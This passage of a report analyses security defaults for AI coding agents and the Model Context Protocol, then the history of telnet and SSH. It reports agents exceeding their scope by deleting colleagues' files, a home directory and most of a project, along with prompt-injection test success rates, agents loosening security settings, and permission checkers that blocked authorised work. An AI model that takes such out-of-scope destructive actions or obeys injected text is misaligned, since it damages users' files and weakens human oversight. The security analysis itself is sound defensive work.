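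This is good evidence that people stop reading prompts, but it probably overstates the classifier's advantage for a careful developer. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no files of their own to lose. The commands were also obviously dangerous, which made them easier for a classifier to catch. Anthropic had written earlier that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. Auto mode has been the default for those people too since August.

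Anthropic also hired Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. The firm ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models without auto mode's protections, so the test provides little evidence about what the classifier adds. Against Codex with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model, the attacks succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% with automatic review. Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, and used its own browser connection rather than either company's.

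Yang, Zhou and colleagues studied a harder problem, in which the danger depends on what the user meant. In one of their tasks, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of ticket numbers but doesn't say whose. Some of the files belong to a colleague. The agent proposes to delete those too, and the permission checker approves.

They gave 128 such tasks to the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code, and recorded every action that reached each product's checker.

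| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions blocked | Out-of-scope actions approved once the request stated the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) | 8% |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) | 20–26% |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) | 20% |

In this sample, none of the checkers was significantly more likely to block an out-of-scope action than an authorised one. Stronger models did not solve the problem. Claude Opus 5.5 appeared to solve it only because it refused to answer the classifier's detailed questions, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. It therefore also blocked far more legitimate actions.

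The main cause was missing information. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule that made the action wrong was not in the request or in anything the tools had returned. When the researchers added a sentence stating which files or jobs the agent could touch, the checkers made far fewer errors, and the agents proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 new runs.

The benchmark's designers deliberately left the requests unclear, so these percentages are not everyday error rates. The added sentences came from the answer key, so they were complete, which users' own instructions rarely are. But the results support Wang, Li and Tian's argument that even a perfect model cannot supply something the user knows and hasn't said. For example, a user who reads a permission prompt properly may recognise a colleague's files. Their other observation, that no deployed system relied on a model alone to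 decide whether an action was safe, was out of date by August.

### Damage to people's files

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub issues, and others came from social media, forums, blogs and a vulnerability database. Of the 290 reports, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 pointed out a weakness without showing harm.

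Among the incidents and attacks, 44% involved overwriting files, 39% deleting them and 17% leaking secrets. In 42%, the harm reached beyond the user's project. In 40% of the cases with a known outcome, the user could not fully recover the files. In one report, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and erased the user's home directory instead, because the shell reads "~" as shorthand for that directory.

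A report could have several causes. The model's errors contributed to 168 reports, weaknesses in the harness to 218, and the user's review to 105. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't give enough information for a sensible decision. For instance, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` doesn't show what the script will do.

Prompt injection contributed to only 21 of the 290 reports, while actions that didn't match what the user wanted contributed to 130. This supports Anthropic's decision to tune its classifier mainly for excessive helpfulness and honest mistakes. Public reports probably understate attacks, though, because users are more likely to notice and report a lost folder than a secretly copied password.

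Wang, Li and Tian attribute every public incident in their own collection to open defaults. But the larger collection includes 97 reports about Claude Code and 61 about Codex, and neither product had an open default. These counts don't show which product is safer, since popular products attract more reports, but they show that a cautious default doesn't prevent harm by itself. Some users turned the protection off because it got in their way. One Cursor user disabled delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

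### Libraries that leave permission to the developer

Developers who build their own agents usually start with fewer protections than people who install a finished product. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) asked what happens in common frameworks if an attacker fully controls the model's output. They drew up eight requirements for containing such an agent. For example, an agent that delegates a task should be able to pass on only its own permissions or narrower ones, and something other than the model should decide whether a call may go ahead.

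LangGraph (LangChain's library for controlling agent workflows), CrewAI and AutoGen met none of the eight by default. MCP's authorisation specification met one fully and five in part. If a developer using any of the three libraries gives an agent a payment tool and injected text makes the model call it, the library makes the payment.

The evidence in *Delegation Without Trust* is weaker than its table of results suggests. Dantuluri and Sundi ran only LangGraph, with a scripted stand-in for the model. They assessed CrewAI and AutoGen by inspecting their code, and MCP by reading its specification. They also work for VotalAI, which sells a product that fills the gap they describe. But they cite a separate study with similar results for LangGraph and two other frameworks, and acknowledge that none of the libraries is presented as an authorisation system.

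Library makers have the same excuse OpenAI had with function calling, since they don't know what a developer's tools will do. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, know which tools their coding agents include. LangChain supplies a component that pauses for human approval, but the developer has to add it and decide which calls it covers.

### How settings spread

People often set up an agent by copying files from someone else. Salerno and colleagues cite research by Gao and others on skills, which are reusable packages of instructions for agents. It found that developers commonly copy skills and adapt the practical steps, but leave the constraints on behaviour largely unchanged. Copying can therefore spread a careful author's limits or a careless author's omissions. *AgentWorm* describes OpenClaw users who put phrases such as "default to action, not permission" in the files that their agents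 read at the start of every session.

Tutorials and example code can have the same effect, as with the short mini-SWE-agent example that leaves out the container. A downloaded project can also include a settings file, so a stranger may have chosen what the agent is allowed to do.

Anthropic has partly closed that route. In July 2026, Claude Code stopped reading instructions for its classifier from a project's local settings file, according to Classmethod's *Main Updates in Claude Code v2.1.207* (2026). It now ignores any setting in a project file that turns on auto mode or the mode that skips permission checks. A project can still select some other modes, including one that approves file edits automatically.

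Agents can pass on permissive settings too, since they write configuration files and start other programs. Zhong and colleagues found reports of agents changing the security settings of users' code editors. Claude Code's classifier blocks attempts to start another agent with its permission checks or sandbox turned off. Models that learned to program from public examples also seem likely to reproduce insecure settings in the code they write for others, but reports of individual incidents can't show how common this is.

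### Fast-changing settings around the same loop

Approval settings show little sign of lock-in. Anthropic took less than five months to turn a research preview into the default on its main individual plans. Soldani, who checks his handbook against Claude Code's documentation, found that Anthropic added 41 documentation pages and removed 29 between August and November. An approval mode doesn't become more valuable to one user when others use it, so these settings don't have increasing returns.

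Individual users' settings mostly become looser over time. Each click on "always allow" expands the agent's permissions, and Wang, Li and Tian found only two systems that supported narrowing them again, OpenClaw and Cursor's administrator policy. Auto mode reverses some of this loosening because it suspends rules broad enough to let an agent run any code. For users who had accumulated such rules, the new default may be stricter than the old one was in practice.

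The agent loop has changed much less. In auto mode, the main model still chooses the next action and reads tool output in the same context as the user's request. Anthropic keeps untrusted text away from the classifier, but the agent has to read web pages and files to do its work. Designs that separate data from control would change this, but vendors would have to rebuild their agents to adopt them.

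Vendors have instead added protections around the loop. Auto mode launched with just over 20 rules about what to block, and by November Anthropic's documentation listed more than 40, including rules about particular ways of undoing changes in Git. This is the kind of patching David described, in which each new rule takes less work than a redesign but all of them together may take more.

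## The Model Context Protocol and the cost of adding security later

Anthropic can change Claude Code's approval rules with a software update. It has less freedom to change the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard it released in November 2024 for connecting agents to outside tools. The programs at the two ends of an MCP connection usually come from different developers, and many security rules work only if both adopt them.

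### One tool call, from agent to server and back

Before MCP, a developer who wanted an agent to use a calendar and a database might have to write a separate connector for each, and a developer with a different agent had to write them again. MCP replaces these connectors with a single message format. The owner of a tool writes a program called an MCP server, which can offer the tool to any agent. An MCP client in the agent's harness connects to these servers.

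In its announcement of the July 2026 version, the Model Context Protocol project (2026) uses a search for otters as its example. The whole exchange works like this:

1. The client asks the server what tools it has. The server returns their names, descriptions and accepted arguments.
2. The harness adds the descriptions to the model's context, alongside the user's request.
3. The model replies with a call to the search tool.
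4. The client sends the call to the server. Without its technical headers, the message is:

```
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "search", "arguments": {"q": "otters"}}}
```

5. The server runs the search and returns the result.
6. The harness appends the result to the context, and the model decides what to do next.

MCP standardises the messages between client and server, and the rest is the ordinary agent loop. An attacker who controls a server can therefore put instructions for the model in the server's tool descriptions as well as in its results.

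A local server is a program that the client starts on the user's computer. The two exchange messages directly through standard input and output (stdio). The server often has the same access to the computer as the client, and it takes any keys it needs from settings on that computer. A remote server runs on another machine, and the client reaches it over the web. Strangers may be able to reach it too, so it needs to check who is calling and what they are allowed to do.

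### Five versions in twenty months

MCP began as a tool for local connections. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) links this origin to the first version's lack of required authentication, or proof of who is calling. Later versions added protection in stages.

| Version | Main security rules for remote servers |
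|---|---|
| November 2024 | No authentication required |
| March 2025 | Optional authorisation, based on a web standard called OAuth 2.1. Recommends Dynamic Client Registration, which lets clients register themselves |
| June 2025 | A server must check that an access token was meant for it and not for some other server |
| November 2025 | Recommends a different registration method and keeps the old one as a fallback |
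| July 2026 | Tightens the checks between clients and login services, and formally deprecates Dynamic Client Registration |

Dhamsania (2026) counts the same changes in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* and warns that older servers may have fallen behind.

A server's owner can still leave out authorisation. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025), part of the March specification, marks it "OPTIONAL", as does a draft of the specification from June 2026. This suits a server with nothing to protect, such as one that provides weather forecasts. But an owner who forgets about authorisation ends up with the same open server as one who decided against it. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe principle, a remote server would reject unauthorised clients unless its owner had declared it public.

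The project's maintainers have been willing to break existing software for other reasons. Until July 2026, a client had to open a session with a server before calling a tool, which could tie the client to one of the server owner's machines. The new version removes sessions so that any machine can answer any call, which makes large services easier to run. The maintainers acknowledged that this was a breaking change and said they did not intend such changes to become normal.

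The same release introduced a policy of keeping each feature for at least twelve months after deprecating it (advising developers to stop adopting it). Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists Dynamic Client Registration as deprecated, so under this policy the maintainers can't remove it before July 2027.

### Client registration and the 96.6% figure

OAuth lets a user give a program access to an account without giving it the password. Suppose an agent needs to read a user's project files through a remote MCP server. The client sends the user's browser to a login service, called an authorisation server, which shows the client's name and asks for consent. If the user agrees, the authorisation server sends a one-time code to the client's return address. The client exchanges the code for a token, which it includes in each call to the MCP server.

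This is safe only if the authorisation server has the client's real name and return address, which it gets through client registration. Developers normally register an application by hand with each service it uses, but MCP users can connect any client to any server, and the two developers may never have heard of each other. Registering 50 clients with 1,000 authorisation servers by hand would take 50,000 registrations. With Dynamic Client Registration, the client sends its own details to the authorisation server and receives an identifier.

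An impostor can also register under the name of a well-known product, give its own return address, and persuade a user to open the consent page. If the user recognises the name and approves, the code goes to the impostor. An authorisation server can prevent this by accepting only certain return addresses.

Zhou and colleagues found flaws in dynamic registration on 115 of the 119 servers they tested, or 96.6%. On 114 of them, an anonymous caller could register any return address. The researchers used their own accounts and didn't take over anyone else's. A real attacker would still have to trick a user into approving.

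They offer two explanations for the high rate. MCP's rules changed so quickly that many developers seem to have built only what clients needed to connect. Ready-made OAuth software also often includes dynamic registration, so that is the easiest option to use. Accepting every return address lets a server work with every client, while checking addresses may turn away a legitimate one.

The figure applies to only some servers with authorisation, although *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) presents it as applying to all of them. Zhou and colleagues found 2,428 servers that used OAuth, of which 1,118 advertised dynamic registration. They tested only servers from this smaller group, and excluded most of those because they were duplicates, didn't work or sat behind company access controls. Flawed OAuth is also common outside MCP. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study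 in which 97 of 100 OAuth providers left at least one known threat unaddressed.

MCP's preferred method since November 2025 has been Client ID Metadata Documents. The client's identifier is a web address where the developer publishes the client's name and return addresses, and the authorisation server reads them there. An impostor can't edit a page on another company's site, but a malicious program on the user's computer can still pose as a legitimate client.

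Before the change, a post on the Model Context Protocol blog presented the new method mainly as a way to solve administrative problems, such as databases filling up with duplicate registrations. It treated impersonation as a separate problem and noted that authorisation servers could restrict return addresses under either method. Much of what Zhou and colleagues found could therefore be fixed without giving up dynamic registration.

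The maintainers kept the old method, dynamic registration, because some authorisation servers don't support the new one. These servers often belong to other companies, and in July the new method was still a draft at the IETF (2026), the internet's main standards body. Under the Model Context Protocol guide to registration, clients should use dynamic registration only if better methods are unavailable. But an impostor can ignore that rule and use dynamic registration on any authorisation server that still accepts it from anyone.

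### The dispute over launching local servers

A client starts a local server by running a command stored in its configuration. MCP's official software development kits (SDKs), which most developers use to build clients and servers, pass this command to the operating system without checking it. Anyone who can change the configuration can therefore choose what the computer runs.

In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* described this as a critical flaw at the core of MCP. The company, which sells security software, listed ten products with vulnerabilities it traced to the design, and said it had run commands on six live platforms. In one of the products, the coding tool Windsurf, a prompt injection could run a command without any action by the user. OX Security argued that Anthropic should fix the problem once, in the SDKs, instead of leaving every developer to find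 it.

OX Security had contacted Anthropic on 7 January, according to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a commentary critical of Anthropic. Anthropic declined to change the design. OX Security says Anthropic called the behaviour expected and said developers were responsible for checking what they put into a configuration. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the reasoning is that MCP's trust model assumes configurations are trustworthy, so each application's maker has to protect them.

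The project later clarified in its *Security Policy* that a malicious local server can already run any code, because the user has started it. The policy adds that the stdio connection "is not a sandbox", and that anyone who wants to run a local server with fewer privileges has to enforce the separation themselves.

Anthropic's position is reasonable when people edit their own configuration. A command line also runs whatever its user types, and that isn't considered a vulnerability. On this view, the fault lies with products that let strangers write the configuration. But OX Security's evidence suggests that developers often make this mistake, and a safer SDK could protect users from it. Agents also make it less safe to assume that the configuration can be trusted, because an agent that reads a stranger's text and can edit files may change a configuration that its owner believes only they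 control.

OX Security proposed two remedies. One was a list of allowed commands, but its own report describes how researchers bypassed such a list in a product called Upsonic. The other was manifest-only execution, in which a client would start only verified servers that have a published description, called a manifest, and would refuse any other command.

Bucknall and colleagues point out that manifest-only execution would have stopped every existing local server from starting, because clients launch all of them with ordinary commands. Each server's author would first have had to publish a manifest in the new format, and client makers would have had to enforce the requirement. OX Security was right that changing the SDKs would spread protection widely, but it would also have spread the breakage. A gradual version, with manifests for new servers and a warning for old ones, would have broken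 less but protected fewer people at first.

Verification also has limits, because a server that passes a check can become malicious in a later version. Bucknall and colleagues describe an unofficial server for the email service Postmark that worked properly for 15 versions before it began secretly copying emails to an outsider.

OX Security's estimates of scale are weaker evidence than its tests. It cited more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances, but one developer can download a library many times, and an application is exposed only if an outsider can influence the command it runs. In *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory*, Smimite considered the report worth reading but thought its technical finding was narrower than the headline implied.

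### How many servers are exposed

In May 2026, Microsoft reported that 15% of remote MCP servers were severely insecure. They allowed unauthenticated access to sensitive internal data and functions, including ticketing systems, HR systems and private code repositories. These servers acted with their own credentials instead of the caller's, so anyone who could reach one could use its access. The figure comes from Microsoft's cloud security product, and the company didn't say how many servers it covered.

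Zhou and colleagues found a higher rate of missing authentication. Of the 7,973 working remote servers they located through internet search engines for security researchers, 40.6% offered their tools to anyone. Most of the open servers they sampled were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data, but one exposed more than 5,000 records from a company's internal customer database, including names and addresses. The search engines can't reach servers inside private networks, so neither figure describes MCP as a whole.

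Authentication doesn't help if the user connects to the wrong server. OX Security also studied 15,465 publicly listed servers (Muncaster, *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn*, September 2026). According to The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), the marketplaces that listed them did no vetting, and some entries pointed to expired domains. Someone else could buy such a domain and respond to the agents that still connect to it.

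The German web host Mittwald offered an MCP server so that customers' AI assistants could manage their accounts. *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach*, by the security engineer Marc David (2026), reports that an attacker exploited a flaw in the server to read customers' session tokens, which prove that a user has already logged in, and compromised 56 customer projects. The flaw was in Mittwald's server, not in MCP itself, but offering the server gave attackers another way in.

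### Whether MCP's defaults are locked in

MCP has grown very quickly. OpenAI adopted it in March 2025. Bucknall and colleagues cite a count of more than 70,000 potential servers by February 2026, about 15 months after MCP's release, and note that the internet took roughly two decades to reach a similar number of connected computers. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put SDK downloads at over 400 million a month, four times the rate at the start of the year. As with OX Security's figure, the number of downloads is not the number of users.

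MCP has increasing returns because new servers attract clients and new clients attract servers, but the same is not necessarily true of all its insecure defaults. The four tests for an established default give different results for the three defaults discussed here.

| Test | Optional authentication | Dynamic registration | Launching by command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did a real alternative exist early? | Yes, remote servers could have required access tokens | Doubtful, since the replacement is still a draft | Probably, but installing a server would have been harder |
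| Did accident or convenience decide? | Largely, because MCP began with local servers | Yes, it let unfamiliar programs connect | Unclear, since Anthropic defends it as a decision about trust |
| Do returns increase with adoption? | Hardly, because one owner can add authentication alone | Yes, through compatible clients and login services | Yes, through compatible clients and servers |
| Is it worse once switching costs are counted? | Yes, if the server holds private data | Yes for new systems, less clearly for old ones | Unknown |

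The second row is the hardest to settle. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), by an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, lists threats in twelve categories and appeared sixteen months after MCP's release. The project's security group still has a shared threat model among its tasks, according to a Model Context Protocol page. Public analysis of attackers therefore came late, but Anthropic may have done some privately in 2024.

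Missing authentication looks more like neglect than lock-in, because the owner of the customer database could have required a login without waiting for anyone else, as long as the company's own clients supported it. Dynamic registration and the launch command are closer to lock-in. A login service that drops dynamic registration loses the clients that support no other method, and a client that stops accepting launch commands loses access to nearly every local server.

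AI models may make old servers harder to retire. Zorz (2026) reported in November, in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*, that coding agents have been installing abandoned MCP servers that appear in their training data. Some of these servers have serious flaws that nobody is fixing. Abandoned software normally loses users as newcomers choose something else, but agents keep adding new users to these servers.

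Bucknall and colleagues argue that MCP risks repeating the history of the internet's protocols, whose designers added security late. They describe practical obstacles to adopting security later, such as the expense of new software and the need to keep old systems working, and economic ones, such as users who each wait for others to switch. Engineers published the current security extensions for the Domain Name System in 2005, yet adoption remains below 10%. Route verification for the Border Gateway Protocol has only recently reached 50% coverage, and web encryption was slow to spread for similar reasons.

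They state that they "do not empirically establish any existing security deficit" in MCP and argue only that the conditions for one are present. The exposure figures show that many servers are insecure, but not that the difficulty of changing MCP keeps them that way. A better test would be how quickly servers adopt the July 2026 rules and how many still accept unrestricted registration a year later.

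Bucknall and colleagues also acknowledge that many attacks on agents exploit the model rather than the protocol, and that nobody has a complete technical solution for those attacks. Companies update models often, so this part of the problem could improve or worsen without any change to MCP.

They go further and call the internet's experience a lower bound on how difficult the change could be for agents. That seems too pessimistic. MCP's maintainers have published five versions in twenty months and removed a central part of the protocol in the latest one. Many developers use the same official SDKs, so a safer default there could reach new projects quickly, although it wouldn't update existing servers.

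### Who can change a default

In December 2025 Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it had founded with OpenAI, Google and other companies under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. A post on the MCP blog said the move would ensure "vendor-neutral governance".

Two lead maintainers hold their posts for life and still have the final say over MCP. Six core maintainers below them make technical decisions. All of the current leaders work for the foundation's top-tier members, which are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The charter limits this tier to eight companies, and each appoints one person to the governing board and one to the technical committee. The next tier shares one seat on the board, and the lower tiers have none. For the first three years, Anthropic, Block and OpenAI can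 each veto changes to the charter.

This concentration of power could help security. Two people could require authentication without having to win over thousands of contributors, and Bucknall and colleagues accept that central control might be necessary. But the people most likely to suffer from a leak, such as customers whose records sit behind an open server, have no vote and cannot remove a maintainer who ignores them. Anderson and Moore's argument about incentives applies here too, since the member companies would lose some compatibility under a stricter rule, while much of the benefit would go to outsiders. Bucknall and colleagues don't accuse anyone of abusing this authority.

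The IETF spreads power more widely. A committee of ten randomly selected contributors fills many of its senior positions, usually for two years, and contributors can start a process to remove a leader. Critics say large companies still dominate the IETF by paying engineers to take part. Secure protocols still spread slowly despite its openness, so more democratic governance would not necessarily make MCP safer.

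The maintainers can change the specification and the official SDKs, but they can't make anyone update a server or follow the rules. Pressure to do so would have to come from customers, regulators or the companies that make clients.

In the United States, NIST announced its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to promote the trusted adoption of agents. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the initiative has so far supported a concept paper on how agents should identify themselves and obtain authorisation, and a request for public comment on agent security. Neither requires MCP's maintainers or server owners to change anything. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that government agencies and large companies could require verified or certified servers for critical uses. Someone would first have to define what a server must do to qualify, and the researchers note that MCP's specification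 still lacks many of the security features such a definition would need.

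## Telnet and its replacement by SSH

Web encryption and secure routing spread slowly because many organisations had to change together. Telnet, an even older internet protocol for logging in to a distant computer and typing commands there, was easier to replace. It normally sends everything, including the password, as readable text. From 1995, administrators could install a free substitute, SSH (Secure Shell), on one machine at a time. Most ordinary computers moved to it, but hundreds of thousands of devices still accept telnet connections from the internet.

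### How telnet exposes a password

A telnet program sends the user's keystrokes to a server and displays whatever the server sends back. If a user types the name `maria` and the password `harbour7` at the server's login prompt, those characters cross the network unchanged. Anyone who can watch the traffic can read them and log in as Maria later.

Telnet also gives Maria no way to check which computer has answered. An attacker who diverts her connection can show her a fake login prompt and collect what she types. Rapid7's *NICER Protocol Deep Dive* (2020), a security company's survey of services exposed to the internet, adds that an attacker in the right position can easily replace commands and responses in the stream.

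### The network telnet was built for

Telnet first appears in a document from September 1969, the year the ARPANET, the US military's research network, began operating. It let a terminal attached to one computer work as if it were attached to another. According to Rapid7, Telnet's designers meant it to be temporary and expected that "more sophisticated subsystems will be developed in time".

*TELNET Protocol Specification* (McKenzie, 1973) reports that an open meeting at the University of California, Los Angeles, drew up a new version of Telnet, and it lists the attendees by name. The version still in use dates from May 1983. *TELNET PROTOCOL SPECIFICATION* (Postel and Reynolds, 1983), which defines that version, addresses "the ARPA Internet community" and gives the protocol's main goal as a standard way to connect terminals and programs.

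The network's users were then a small, closed group, mostly academics, and few people imagined that the public would ever join. Bucknall and colleagues write that the community considered strong security both infeasible and undesirable. They quote the argument that scholars "should not have to build walls as high as the sky", because walls would obstruct the flow of information and skilled colleagues could climb them anyway. This rough threat model was fairly reasonable while the network's users largely knew each other, but it became wrong as strangers joined.

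In November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from machine to machine and disabled more than 6,000 computers, about a tenth of those on the internet. The Morris worm was the first widely noticed warning that one person could abuse the trust on which the whole network relied. It was not direct evidence against telnet, because it did not work by eavesdropping on telnet sessions.

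### The password thefts of 1994

Attackers began to exploit readable passwords on a large scale in the early 1990s. On 3 February 1994, CERT/CC, a Carnegie Mellon University team that coordinates responses to attacks, published a warning about stolen logins. According to USENIX's *CERT advisories*, the team had gone in one week from receiving a few isolated reports to seeing signs that intruders might have compromised tens of thousands of systems.

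The intruders broke into one computer through an unpatched flaw and gained full control. They then switched its network connection to "promiscuous mode", which made the computer read all the traffic passing it, not just the traffic addressed to it. A monitoring program recorded up to the first 128 keystrokes of every new session that used telnet, the file-transfer protocol FTP or the similar login command rlogin. This usually captured the computer's name, the username and the password, which people type at the start. The intruders could use each stolen password to get into another computer and repeat the process. Some of the computers they controlled belonged to internet service providers, which carried many customers' sessions.

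CERT/CC told sites to change their passwords and, where possible, to disable promiscuous mode. It considered these measures temporary and concluded that the only effective long-term solution was to stop sending reusable passwords in readable form. It listed several products that generated one-time passwords, including a free one called S/KEY. The server accepts each one-time password only once, so someone who intercepts it can't reuse it.

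In August 1994, after reports of attacks on the routers that direct internet traffic, the network researcher Farber (1994) wrote in *HACK ATTACKS ON NETWORK INFRASTRUCTURE* that everyone had known for years that the network was vulnerable. "It was cheaper to hope it would not happen," he added. He was writing about the router attacks, not telnet specifically, but CERT/CC later reported that intruders were using the same eavesdropping method to steal router passwords.

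### Why SSH spread

Someone found a password-stealing program on a Finnish university's network in 1995. Tatu Ylönen, a researcher there, wanted a safe way to log in to his own company remotely. He read up on cryptography and had SSH ready three months later, according to SC Magazine's *How a 1995 hacking incident led this researcher to create secure shell*.

SSH does telnet's job through an encrypted connection. Ylonen (1996), in *SSH*, describes how the first version set it up:

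1. The server sends the client two public keys, which anyone can use to encrypt a message that only the server can decrypt. One of them permanently identifies the server, and the other changes every hour.
2. The client compares the permanent key with the one it has on file for that server.
3. The client invents a random session key, encrypts it with both public keys and sends it.
4. The server decrypts the session key and returns an encrypted confirmation, which proves that it holds the matching private keys.
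5. The user logs in, with a password if they like, and the session key encrypts everything they type.

An eavesdropper now sees only scrambled data, and an impostor fails at the fourth step. One-time passwords offered less protection because, as Ylönen pointed out, an attacker could wait until the user had logged in and then take over the open connection.

SSH also had a permissive default. A client connecting to a server for the first time normally accepted whatever key it received and stored it for later connections. An attacker who intercepted that first connection could pose as the server. No public system for verifying keys existed yet, and Ylönen explained that accepting unknown keys made SSH usable in most environments. Cautious users could set SSH to refuse unknown keys. The default is not fail-safe, but it is defensible by Saltzer and Schroeder's standard because Ylönen had weighed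 the risk.

SSH was also easy to adopt. In July 1995, Ylonen (1995, *ANNOUNCEMENT*) offered it free of charge as a "complete replacement" for rlogin and two related commands, and promised that it would also fix some of their annoyances. On most Unix systems, an administrator could install it with three short commands. Starting a session took about a second on an ordinary computer with a local connection. Over long distances, SSH could be faster than telnet because it compressed the data.

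By Ylönen's count, thousands of sites in at least 50 countries were using SSH by March 1996, eight months after its release. Encryption laws were a larger obstacle to its adoption than the software itself. Ylönen warned that Americans who offered SSH for download might violate U.S. rules on exporting encryption, which carried penalties of up to ten years in prison, and that even possessing SSH might be illegal in France and Russia.

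At first, administrators had to know about SSH and fetch it themselves. That changed after Ylönen's later versions stopped being free. In September 1999, the developers of OpenBSD, a free operating system, started their own version from his older code. They included it in the release of 1 December 1999, according to OpenBSD's *OpenSSH Project History*. OpenBSD's press release *OpenSSH* (1999) stressed that the program was "no longer third-party add-on". Miller (2004) recalls in *The OpenSSH project turns five years old* that most free operating systems included OpenSSH within a year of the project's start. Sun added SSH to its commercial system Solaris in 2002.

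Adoption figures from this period are incomplete. Provos and Honeyman (*ScanSSH*, 2001) probed more than two million random internet addresses each month from July 2000 to June 2001. After excluding networks that appeared to have blocked their scans, they found that the number of SSH servers grew steadily. In their own department at the University of Michigan, 44 of 62 active computers ran an SSH server.

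Their scans also tracked the replacement of SSH's flawed first protocol with an improved one. The share of SSH servers that supported the new protocol rose from about 15% to almost 50% in a year. Most of the increase came from servers that accepted both versions, so users and servers didn't have to upgrade on the same day.

SSH servers also needed security fixes after they replaced telnet. In February 2001, researchers found a serious security hole in most SSH servers, and 90% of the SSH servers at the University of Michigan had known security problems. Provos and Honeyman sent lists of vulnerable machines to the university's administrators, and two months later the share had fallen below 20%.

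### How many telnet servers remain

Rapid7 observed that by 2020 the standard installations of Windows, macOS and Ubuntu no longer included even a telnet client. Counts of the remaining telnet servers depend heavily on the method. Softpedia's *SSH adoption is gaining ground over Telnet* (2016) reported an early scan by Rapid7. TechRadar's *Experts flag around 800,000 Telnet servers exposed to remote attacks* cited a January 2026 count by the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that scans the internet for insecure systems. The security company TXOne Networks used the search engine Shodan for its count in the same month.

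| Date | Telnet services found | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 14.8 million | Open telnet ports (Softpedia, citing Rapid7) |
| 2020 | 2.83 million | Hosts that Rapid7 identified as running telnet (Rapid7) |
| January 2026 | About 800,000 | Telnet on its usual port, 23 (TechRadar, citing Shadowserver) |
| January 2026 | Over 214,000 | Hosts that Shodan recognised as telnet by their responses, on any port (TXOne Networks) |

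The two counts from January 2026 differ by a factor of almost four, so the size of the fall since 2016 depends partly on the definition used. Rapid7's comparison of 2019 and 2020 is more reliable, and it showed a 13% decline.

A few companies can also change the total substantially. In 2020, Telecom Argentina's network alone contained 1.32 million of the hosts, or 47%. Among the hosts whose maker Rapid7 could identify, the most common makers were the networking equipment companies Cisco (about 278,000), Huawei (108,000) and MikroTik (74,000). Rapid7 concluded that most of the telnet services on the largest providers' networks ran on the providers' own equipment rather than their customers'.

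In 2026, Shadowserver counted about 380,000 exposed telnet services in Asia, 170,000 in South America and 100,000 in Europe. It says telnet is often exposed on old internet-connected devices, such as video recorders for security cameras. Jaffe (2026) found in *Compromised DVRs and Finding Them in the Wild* that many of these recorders still have their factory password.

### The 2026 flaw in GNU's telnet server

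On 20 January 2026, the maintainers of a telnet server from the GNU project disclosed that anyone could log in to it without a password. *GNU InetUtils Security Advisory* (Josefsson, 2026) explains that a telnet client can send the server a username in advance, which the server passes to `login`, the program that checks passwords. The `-f` option tells `login` to skip the check because another program has already made it. If a client sent `-f root` as its username, `login` read `-f` as the option and opened a session for root, the account with full control of the machine.

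A programmer had introduced the fault in March 2015, and it went unreported for almost 11 years. It received a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. Attackers began using it the day after the disclosure. *-f Around and Find Out* (hrbrmstr and Orbie, 2026), a post for the monitoring company GreyNoise, reports 60 attempts from 18 addresses by early on 22 January.

Most of the 800,000 exposed telnet services run software other than the vulnerable GNU server, although some reports treated them all as vulnerable. The *January 27 Advisory* (2026) from Censys, a company that maps the internet, found 3,130 exposed hosts that appeared to run the GNU server, or about one for every 250 services in Shadowserver's count. Few general-purpose computers were at risk either. To demonstrate the attack on a Linux laptop, Josefsson had to install the server and edit a configuration line that kept it switched off.

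The flaw was a programming mistake, so encrypting the traffic would not have prevented it. It better illustrates the risk of keeping an old service running after most people have stopped looking at it. Josefsson's first recommendation was "Do not run a telnetd server at all" (telnetd is the server program). Even so, the number of exposed GNU servers did not fall over the next seven weeks. Censys' *March 18 Advisory* (2026) counted 3,362 when researchers disclosed another critical flaw in the same program.

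The maintainers' first fix cleaned up the values that clients sent. In April they changed the default, according to release notes hosted by Openwall (2026). The server now ignores every such setting from a client unless the administrator has listed it as acceptable. The maintainers explain in the notes that attackers could use many different settings to gain privileges, which makes a list of forbidden ones hard to complete. The new default follows Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe principle and came 43 years after telnet's current standard.

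### Why servers changed and devices did not

Telnet had increasing returns, since a telnet client is useless without servers that support the protocol. But the group that had to change together was small. A university administrator with ten servers could add SSH to one server at a time, leave telnet running beside it, and switch telnet off once the users had moved, whether or not other universities did the same.

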